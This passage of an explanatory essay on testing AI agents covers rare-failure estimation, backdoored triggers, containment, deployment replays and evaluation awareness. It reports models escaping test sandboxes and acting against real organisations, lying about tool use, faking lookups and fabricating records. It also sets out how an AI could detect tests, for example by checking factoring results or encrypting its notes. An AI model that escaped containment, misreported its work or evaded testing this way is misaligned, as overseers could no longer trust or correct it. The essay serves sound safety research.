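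Littlewood and Strigini defended the demand for a number, which some engineers thought was pointless and invited self-deception. They argued that a calculation showing how little anyone knows about a system before it enters service helps the people who must decide whether to use it. They also reported that fast emulators had made very long tests practical. The main doubts then became whether the emulated surroundings were right and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. The same doubts arise with an emulated AI. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in 10^9 demands, compared with once in 10^7 for a plant designed twenty years earlier.

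A more constructive response was to change the systems. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that engineers should design critical systems so that they can be rigorously validated. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later analysed a design with two channels, a complex one whose failure rate testers can measure and one so simple that it may contain no faults. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses that an assessor can then bound the risk by multiplying two probabilities. If testing shows that the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor puts the chance of any fault in the simple one at 1 in 1,000, the risk of system failure is at most about 1 in 10^7 per demand, provided the two judgements are independent.

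In the tidying agent, the language model is already the complex channel, and the wrapper that refuses deletions is the simple one. Thirty thousand test runs of the model and a careful proof about the wrapper could support a claim that would take 30 million runs by testing alone, but only for harms that the wrapper can block.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Most test runs of a well-behaved agent contain no failures. A tester can learn more from each run by making failures more frequent and then correcting the count for the increase.

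The simplest way is stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for failures too rare to appear in their replays. The tester divides the jobs into types, tests the risky types more heavily, and weights each type's failure rate by its share of real jobs:

overall rate = Σ (share of type s) × (failure rate within type s).

Suppose one job in 1,000 gives the agent permission to delete backups. To show that the agent wipes backups in fewer than one job in 10^7 overall, the tester needs to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 among those jobs. That takes 30,000 clean runs, compared with 30 million under random sampling. This reduction depends on knowing that the agent cannot wipe a backup in the other 999 jobs. If it could, the tester would have to bound the rate for those jobs too, and most of the reduction would disappear.

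Importance sampling changes the model and keeps the input. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal state as it writes, which pushes it towards harmful replies. They sample k replies x₁, …, x_k to a request c from the unsafe version and calculate

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ).

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give to the reply, and h is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original writes harmful replies once in a million times and the unsafe version once in a hundred, with each harmful reply 10,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version. Among 10,000 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so together they count as 0.01 failures in 10,000 samples, or one in a million. Getting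 100 harmful replies from the original would take about 100 million samples.

The method works only if the unsafe version can write every harmful reply that the original can. Otherwise the estimate misses some harmful replies, and the tester cannot tell from the samples. The tester also needs the probability of every token under both versions, so an outsider who sees only a closed model's text cannot use the method.

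Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely token, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply when each was sampled randomly 10,000 times. Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed only 500 to measure risks of around 1 in 10,000. Innocuous rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request is a poor predictor of the risk of another.

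Long runs are harder because the correction for a whole reply is the product of the corrections for its tokens, so small differences compound. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. A few samples can then carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate depends on whether they happened to be drawn. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the unsafe version's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The method needs no initial examples of the failure, only a smooth score to guide the training towards it.

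For events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The same gain would cut the 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the last line of the table above to about 4 × 10^22, well within what a large developer can run. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to that case. The 800-fold figure comes from simple events, in which particular tokens appear, and the largest model in the experiments had 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates are also imprecise. On the smaller model, with 128 samples each, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

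Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but pause its partly written outputs at intervals. They then move the sampling budget to the outputs that look most likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal state. In methods of this kind, a tester who continues one partial run in four ways gives each continuation a quarter of the run's weight, which keeps the total correct. This would suit agents whose early steps are already stored. But an estimator that finds no failures returns zero, which a verifier could easily mistake for evidence that failures don't occur. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods do return zero in the rarest cases.

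### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

These methods mostly measure one input at a time, whereas a service receives millions of different ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst of a small number of inputs to forecast the worst of a large number. Each input has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Inputs with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10^9 would both look safe in a single trial, but the first is a warning that a larger set may include inputs more likely to produce the behaviour.

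Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and a straight line means it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

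In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to extract instructions from Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

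The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the model's standing instructions. Its probability estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two given options may differ from what it does when free to act.

With only ten points, one unusual query can tilt the line. The study extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and it didn't test what happens when the queries change after release, as they would if attackers learned from their failures. Measuring one specific answer also misses the same answer worded differently. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates, and report that these also predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

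OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, and it also searches for rare failures directly. It gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to alter tasks and surroundings until the model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. A search like this can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in use, and an unsuccessful search doesn't quantify the risk.

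### Inputs that no tester can produce

Extrapolation works if risk rises gradually from moderately risky inputs to very risky ones, but in software it may not rise that way. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers can test a bridge by overloading it, because it fails under too much of some identifiable stress, whereas programs fail on specific combinations of events that may look unremarkable.

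In the extreme case, a system behaves well except on inputs that contain something the tester cannot supply, such as news of an event that has not happened yet or the answer to a problem that nobody has the computing power to solve. Somebody could have tampered with the system to make it behave this way, or it might have come to treat such an input as proof that it is no longer being tested.

On every input that a tester can produce, this system gives the same outputs with the same probabilities as an honest system that is otherwise identical. Each test result is therefore equally likely from either system, so no number of results can shift the odds between them. Only other evidence, such as who had access to the training or what the weights contain, can change the verifier's initial suspicion.

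The rule of three is still correct here, because it bounds the failure rate on inputs drawn the way the tester draws them, and that rate is zero. Stratified sampling doesn't help, because the tester has no examples of the dangerous type of input. Extrapolation doesn't help either, because the tested inputs show no trend of increasing risk to extend. Exact emulation has the same problem, since the copy fails only on the same input as the original.

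The usual reply is that the disposition must exist somewhere inside the system. A model's output depends only on its weights, its input and its random draws. If two models would respond differently to some future input, their weights or the software around them must already differ. A verifier who has the weights could look for the part that recognises the input, or the part that produces the bad behaviour, without having the input.

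The sampling experiments partly support this. Angell and colleagues got models to give harmful replies by changing their internal state without changing the request, and Liu and colleagues found signs in the internal state that a rare event was about to happen. But those models already produced the behaviour now and then on ordinary inputs, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. A disposition that stays inactive on every available input leaves no such traces to learn from. It must be somewhere in the weights, but researchers may not be able to find it there. A later section covers how far they have got.

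## Imitating the world around the system

Clean test runs put a bound on an agent's failure rate only if they resemble real runs. Realistic requests are not enough, because even an exact copy of the file-tidying agent may act differently from the original if the file server's replies are wrong. A tester therefore has to connect the agent to its real surroundings or imitate them.

### A world that nothing can leave

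In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people should first create advanced AIs inside virtual worlds, which are simulated environments running on a computer. An AI could do as it liked there without acting directly on the real world. Its makers would watch it in many different settings and then decide whether to let it out. He called the ideal version, from which nothing at all could escape, a "leakproof" singularity. (A singularity here is a runaway process in which each generation of AIs designs a more intelligent one.)

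Chalmers thought this ideal was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI's makers can learn nothing from it without observing it, and once they observe it, information from the virtual world can influence them. An AI far more intelligent than people, with some knowledge of human psychology, could work out what to say or do to get them to release it. Its makers would also have to stop information from leaking in, by not talking to the AI, keeping human writing from it, and removing any sign that its world was designed. Chalmers expected even these precautions to fail against such an AI, but still recommended keeping early systems in virtual worlds, which he thought safer than giving them bodies.

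Language models violate one of these conditions from the start, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Some informal evidence also suggests that people make poor guards. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) cites a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeeper to release him, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result.

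Chalmers also pointed out that simulating anything like an entire physical world would take an enormous amount of processing. He preferred a virtual world with simple physics, with the AI running as a separate process. Testing the tidying agent takes fairly little computation, less than either of these worlds. The agent perceives only the text that its commands return, not the building that houses the file server, so the tester only has to imitate that text, though it is hard to get right.

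### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues wanted a container in which researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without already knowing what it could do or what its goals were. Their example is an AI trained only to get high scores in *Super Mario Brothers*, a goal that could still lead it out of the test environment. The AI would explore the game's bugs just as it explored running and jumping. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code on the console, which lets them set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold. If the software around the game can record larger numbers, the AI has a reason to break out of the emulated console too, into the computer that runs it. From there it might discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores.

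They list six requirements for a container:

- It blocks every unintended channel. This includes the internet, but also radio interference from the hardware, deleted files left on a disk, and anything the AI could store for a later test.
- It protects logs and debugging information, so that researchers see the computation that actually took place.
- It supports automatic checks that stop the AI if something goes wrong, and that the AI can neither remove nor study in detail.
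- It makes runs reproducible, with all randomness coming from a recorded starting number.
- It allows researchers to restore the hardware to its original state after each test.
- It prevents simultaneous tests from communicating with each other.

Reproducibility is the same thing as exact emulation. Several of the other requirements protect the evidence more than they protect the outside world. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) argues that an unsafe AGI would probably be motivated to falsify its tests, so researchers need barriers for reliable results as well as for safety. Physically disconnecting the computer closes many channels but doesn't stop an AI from altering its own test records.

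No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues proposed layering existing tools so that an AI that broke through one would face another, while detectors in the outer layers would alert the developers. They also sorted containment measures by the burden they impose. A "light" measure takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. A "heavy" one, such as allowing the AI to answer only multiple-choice questions, severely limits its usefulness. Testing a tidying agent this way would be very safe, but it would not show how the agent tidies.

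They also recognised that developers learn about an AI's abilities and motives mainly by testing it, so the tests that would show whether it is safe to test may themselves be dangerous.

### Closed tests and open tests

In a closed environment, the agent cannot hurt anybody, but much of what it would encounter in deployment is missing, so testers won't see any behaviour that depends on it. In an open environment, the agent gets real responses but can do real damage. Williams and colleagues describe this dilemma for agents that use tools. Reconstructing the exact state of every outside system may be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems can cause the very leaks and damage that the test was meant to predict.

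This happened several times in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found six in which they had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, 2026). The models had been told that the environment was simulated and offline, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

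The harm was real, but it is doubtful evidence of the models' intentions. A model that attacked a company after reading that every target was simulated might not have done so if its instructions had been accurate. It would be more worrying if a model found signs that the target was real and continued the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left its test connected to the live internet. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action online against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source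 project. In an offline copy of the challenge, the institute would have seen at most failed connections.

A sandbox that contained earlier models may fail to contain the next one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model was told to post its results only to the company's chat system, while the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and published them. The sandbox had looked secure partly because earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

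### Replaying real conversations

A third option is to record what a real environment supplied to an earlier system and use the recording to test the new one. Williams and colleagues developed a method of this kind at OpenAI, called deployment simulation. It uses real conversations with an old model, but no user ever receives the new model's replies. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. In each, pick a message from the user, keep everything up to that message, and delete the rest.
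2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, and write a fixed set of grading instructions for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
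5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

The forecast for category c is r_c(X → Y), the rate at which a candidate X misbehaves in conversations recorded from an old model Y. The rate after release is r_c(X). The two can differ because users may talk to X differently, or because the replay may not reproduce the live service.

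The researchers applied this to four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with personal identifiers removed. They excluded business customers, coding agents, and conversations with attached files. Another language model graded each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine included making up tool results, claiming to have finished work it had not done, and claiming to be working in the background.

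Replaying a chat takes about as much computation as answering it the first time. A million ordinary queries of the size used earlier would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to pre-train it. Grading adds to this, but the total is still small for a developer.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the harmful-content categories. Among the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%.

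Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the replays got 12 right and the challenging prompts 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. On the other ten cases, the replays got nine right and the challenging prompts seven. With the smaller changes included, the replays got 20 of 27 right and the challenging prompts 16. The replays look better, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it appear. The replays are also more practical, since one random sample of conversations covers every category and nobody has to write a separate test for each.

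Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who expected no change would probably also get a high correlation, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others for every model.

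The researchers therefore compared the replays with that forecast, in which each rate stays the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories but were no better overall (p = 0.66). They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A no-change forecast works well when rates change little, but a verifier doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

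| GPT-5.4, incidents per 100,000 replies | Previous model's rate | Forecast from replays | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The total score depends heavily on a few common categories, because it measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, and errors about frequent events affect it most. The replays correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as its predecessor, an increase the no-change forecast missed. They also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. Without the fabricated-facts category, the replays would have had a better total score than the no-change forecast.

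OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly in advance. Williams and colleagues filed one set before the release in March 2026, improved their replay software after it, and filed a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows the second set, so its forecasts were not made before release, although the outcomes could not have influenced them. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected mistakes in both comparison forecasts. They reported both corrections, even though these made the replays look worse. They no longer count the replays' advantage over challenging prompts in predicting rates (p = 0.047) as a confirmed result.

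### Tracing the errors

The largest error, the 21-fold underestimate mentioned in the previous section, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had looked something up. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this. The researchers later found that an audit of replays would have caught it before release, even though it was absent from earlier models' recorded conversations. The method can therefore reveal a new kind of misbehaviour even when its estimate of how common that misbehaviour will be in the next model is badly wrong.

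To find out where such errors came from, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour must come from the replay environment, apart from chance. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they also compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to the previous model's users, both in the replay environment.

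Most of the large errors came from flaws in the imitated environment. With a perfect imitation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. They consider it good news that most of the large errors came from the imitation, because engineers can improve an imitation more easily than they can foresee how people will use a new product.

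A verifier can do part of this check before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known record. The environment is wrong if the results differ from the record. If they match, the environment is good enough for the old model, but the new model may use tools in ways that expose differences the old one never encountered.

Within a single model's time in service, the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than it did between one model and the next. This suggests that changes in the conversations also affect the rate, and that testers should replay the most recent conversations available. The cause is uncertain, though, because OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods.

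### A model that plays the tools

A chat replay needs one new reply from the model, but an agent's job may include hundreds of tool calls, each with a result that depends on what the agent has already done. A recording of an earlier run can't supply these results if the new agent acts differently. For example, if it moves a folder that the old agent left alone, the recorded file listings are wrong from then on.

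Williams and colleagues used a second language model as a simulator. Whenever the agent under test issues a command, the simulator writes what the tool would probably have returned, without affecting any live system. They tested this on about 120,000 coding jobs that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the agent under test and GPT-5.4 as the simulator.

The simulator had four aids. It could read the record of the original job, so that a repeated command would return the same output and a temporary fault in the original could recur. It had a copy of the code from that time in a sealed container, where it could run commands that needed nothing from outside. It could search a database of past commands and replies to see what a given tool's output normally looks like. It could also read from network services, but not change anything on them.

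To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared opening of a job and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it ran with all four. Random guessing would give 50%, so with all four aids the judge could no longer tell the endings apart.

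This is close to the standard that Christiano suggested for imitations of a mind, but applied to the tools. It has a similar weakness, because the judge measures whether a reply is plausible, not whether the real server would have sent it. Suppose the simulator writes a convincing listing of the shared folder but leaves out an old backup. The judge detects nothing odd, the agent has no backup to wipe, and the test misses the failure it was meant to find. The result also depends on the judge, since a more capable one, or the agent itself, might detect what GPT-5.4 missed.

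The agents' behaviour is better evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding jobs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. OpenAI describes the simulated rates as "just about" within the margin of error. So the imitation was apparently good enough to estimate how often common kinds of misbehaviour occur.

The simulator is probably least reliable when the new model does something unusual. Williams and colleagues say that the original record helps less once the new model takes a very different path. The simulator must then rely on the other aids or invent a reply, and these are often the runs a verifier most wants to see.

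Imitating the environment in this way, including any searches of files and databases, takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the agent, far less than simulating a world. Suppose the tester of the tidying agent uses a simulator the same size as the agent, which reads the original record and the new job as it unfolds, at 200,000 tokens each. If the simulator keeps its earlier results, it adds about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to the agent's 2 × 10^16, so a test takes about three times as much computation as the job itself. Searches would add to this figure.

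### Testing from outside with public chats

Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

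*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined this in more detail with five models. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is too imprecise to decide whether a rate is acceptable, but it separates rare problems from common ones because the actual rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate, even though the WildChat conversations predate the behaviour.

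The method did much worse on the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as misreporting tools or claiming to have completed a task, with errors about 37 times as large as in the others. Two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they provide little evidence about a 100-step job. An outsider also cannot normally read a model's private reasoning, which some graders rely on. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and roughly tripled the error for one category, concealed uncertainty.

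Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour. The replay ranking of these models agreed with the Petri ranking on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll found this surprising and could not say whether ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks or whether both rankings mostly reflect everyday faults. They also acknowledged that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models.

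### Screening agents at a bank

The digital bank Nubank uses a related method for its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which language models play both the customers and the tools. For example, when a simulated customer complains that a card has not arrived and the agent looks up the delivery, the simulator generates a delivery record and keeps it consistent for the rest of the conversation. To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent. They report a high correlation between the versions' simulated and real scores.

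Four versions are very few for a correlation, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. But Nubank needs less from its simulation than OpenAI does, because it only wants to know which version is better, not how often each will fail, and it then tests the winner on real customers. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations, it picked a replacement model that raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points in a live trial. A bank can finish the test on its customers because a slightly worse agent does limited harm, but a live trial would be a poor way to find out whether an agent wipes backups.

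### What the recordings leave out

Replays are a reliable guide only if the future resembles the recorded past. Williams and colleagues warn that a more capable model, a new tool or a world event may change what people ask for, and that their results don't show how well the method would work if models' capabilities suddenly expanded. An attack on the new agent, such as planting instructions in a shared folder, will appear in the recordings only if somebody tried it on the old one. The recordings also stop at the user's last message, so each test covers a single reply. In early experiments with chats, the researchers found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but with an agent the damage often occurs in later turns.

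Replays are also limited by their graders, which often depend on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. Future models might reason less legibly or learn to conceal their aims. Replays still cannot reliably find very rare failures, for the statistical reasons in the previous section. However, models find replays about as hard to recognise as real use, an advantage the next section discusses.

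OpenAI encountered some of these limits with a model that could work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published a month after the work on deployment simulation, reports that the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI suspended access to it. The company concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" real ones, and that developers should therefore release models gradually, monitor them and be ready to withdraw them.

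Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a whole job as it unfolds and can pause it. To test the monitor, the company rebuilt a few of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It also said that the model might not misbehave in the same way each time, partly because of randomness and because the rebuilt environments were imperfect copies.

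## Whether the system can tell that it is being tested

A system may notice that it is being tested if the test environment is an imperfect copy of the real one. Suppose the file-tidying agent opens a shared folder in which every file has the same creation time and the only employees are Jane Doe and John Smith. It might conclude that the job is a test and treat the backup more carefully than it would on an ordinary night. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises, or reasons, that it is being tested.

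### What a test has to achieve

A test has to draw out the behaviour that the system would show in real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on LessWrong, treats this as a core requirement. A system that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway causes no problem. A test that the system takes for real use can still mislead the verifier if it imitates the wrong job. In the post's example, a model designs a company's security infrastructure in a test that it believes is real work, but its makers then use it in a different security role.

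If test requests were exactly like real ones, the system would have to treat them alike whatever its intentions, because its output depends only on its weights, its input and its random draws. A near match gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose half of all requests are tests, and the best possible detector can correctly label 51% of requests as test or real. The system's failure rate in tests can then differ from its rate in real use by at most two percentage points. If the difference were larger, a detector could beat 51% by checking whether the system fails on each request.

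A margin of two percentage points works well for common faults but is useless for rare ones. A system that wiped no backups in tests could wipe a backup in one of every 50 real jobs and still be within the margin.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers may call a model evaluation-aware because it can tell tests from real use when asked, because it writes in its reasoning, unprompted, that it is probably in a test, or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Only the change in behaviour spoils a test, and the other two are weak evidence that such a change is happening.

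Most measurements count remarks about being tested in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed models with public weights on scenarios in which an agent might misbehave, and found that most made almost no such remarks. But a model could act on a suspicion it never writes down, which anyone reading only its output would miss. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on LessWrong, Anthropic's Mythos behaved as though it knew about a test, without any sign of this in its chain of thought.

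A model can also write "this looks like a test" and then do what it would have done anyway. To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, an experimenter has to raise or lower that awareness while keeping the task the same.

### The argument from hard computations

Some writers think that nobody could hide a test from a sufficiently capable AI. One version of their argument uses problems that take enormous computation to solve but very little to check. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from a large enough product in a reasonable time. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using many machines, which together did as much work as a single processor core would do in about 2,700 years.

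Suppose an AI appears to have access to a large data centre. It can check whether the data centre exists:

1. It chooses a number that a data centre of that size could factor in a month.
2. It asks for the factors.
3. It multiplies them together and compares the product with its number.

If the AI is in a simulation, and the tester has a thousandth of the computing power that the AI's surroundings appear to have, the tester would need 83 years to find the factors. So correct factors are good evidence that the surroundings have at least as much computing power as they appear to.

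If no factors come back, that proves little, because real data centres also refuse requests and break down. Correct factors show that somebody has the computing power to find them, but that could be a tester with a very large machine. Also, no one has proved that factoring is as hard as it seems.

An AI with harmful aims would not need to recognise tests, though. Like the system described earlier, it could behave well until it received an answer that no tester could have supplied.

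### What the tester controls

The tester can fool the AI without factoring anything or using much computation, because the tester supplies all of the AI's inputs and has full access to its memory. If the AI uses a tool to multiply the factors, the tester can make the tool report that they are correct. If the AI does the multiplication itself, the tester can pause the emulation, change the result and let it continue. The tester can also return the AI to its state before the check, so that it doesn't remember making one.

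Defenders of the argument answer that a suspicious AI could make its later work depend on the factors, for example by using them as the key to its own encrypted notes, so that false factors would make the notes unreadable. The tester would then have to find and fake every later step that relied on the factors. An AI might also learn to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it (homomorphic encryption), and the tester could then no longer tell which parts of its memory to change. The defenders add that anyone who could keep up such a deception as the AI became more capable would understand it well enough to build a trustworthy AI, and would have no need to fool it.

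Emulation lets a tester retry a deception that the AI has seen through. The tester can fix the flaw and start again from a saved copy of the AI, which remembers nothing of the earlier attempt. But the tester has to notice that the deception failed, and the AI may give no sign of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a related plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The plan is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When the AI reaches the real world, it might suspect another test and behave well out of caution. They say they have heard this plan from senior people at AI companies.

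Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would recognise the real world. The real world is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its physical laws look like those of a complete world, unlike the rules of a computer game with an AI added to it. The world would also react to the AI's actions in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI made a superhumanly clever stock trade, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day, and the AI's operators could not plausibly invent the pattern of those trades. The AI might still wonder whether the universe itself is simulated, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for it to think that such simulators would want it to be kind to people.

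These are good reasons to doubt that uncertainty would restrain a superintelligence with wide access to the world, but they apply much less to a system with a narrow job. The file-tidying agent sees only text from a file server, both in tests and in real use. It cannot trade shares or borrow a data centre to confirm that it is in the real world, and its tester only has to imitate the file server. An agent with a budget and open internet access is closer to the case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

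### Today's models and hypothetical ones

Some of the premises are already true. Testers have far less computing power than the world as a whole, and current models recognise many tests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, in which the evaluation organisation METR found that the model "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and adapts its approach to the kind of test.

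The other premises require a hypothetical AI that wants to know whether it is being tested so that it can act against its makers, can make its later thinking depend on a hard computation, and can hide its thoughts from people who have its weights. The models in the studies below did none of this. They recognised tests from odd details in the material or from the kind of task they were given, and testers can address both.

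### How well models recognise tests

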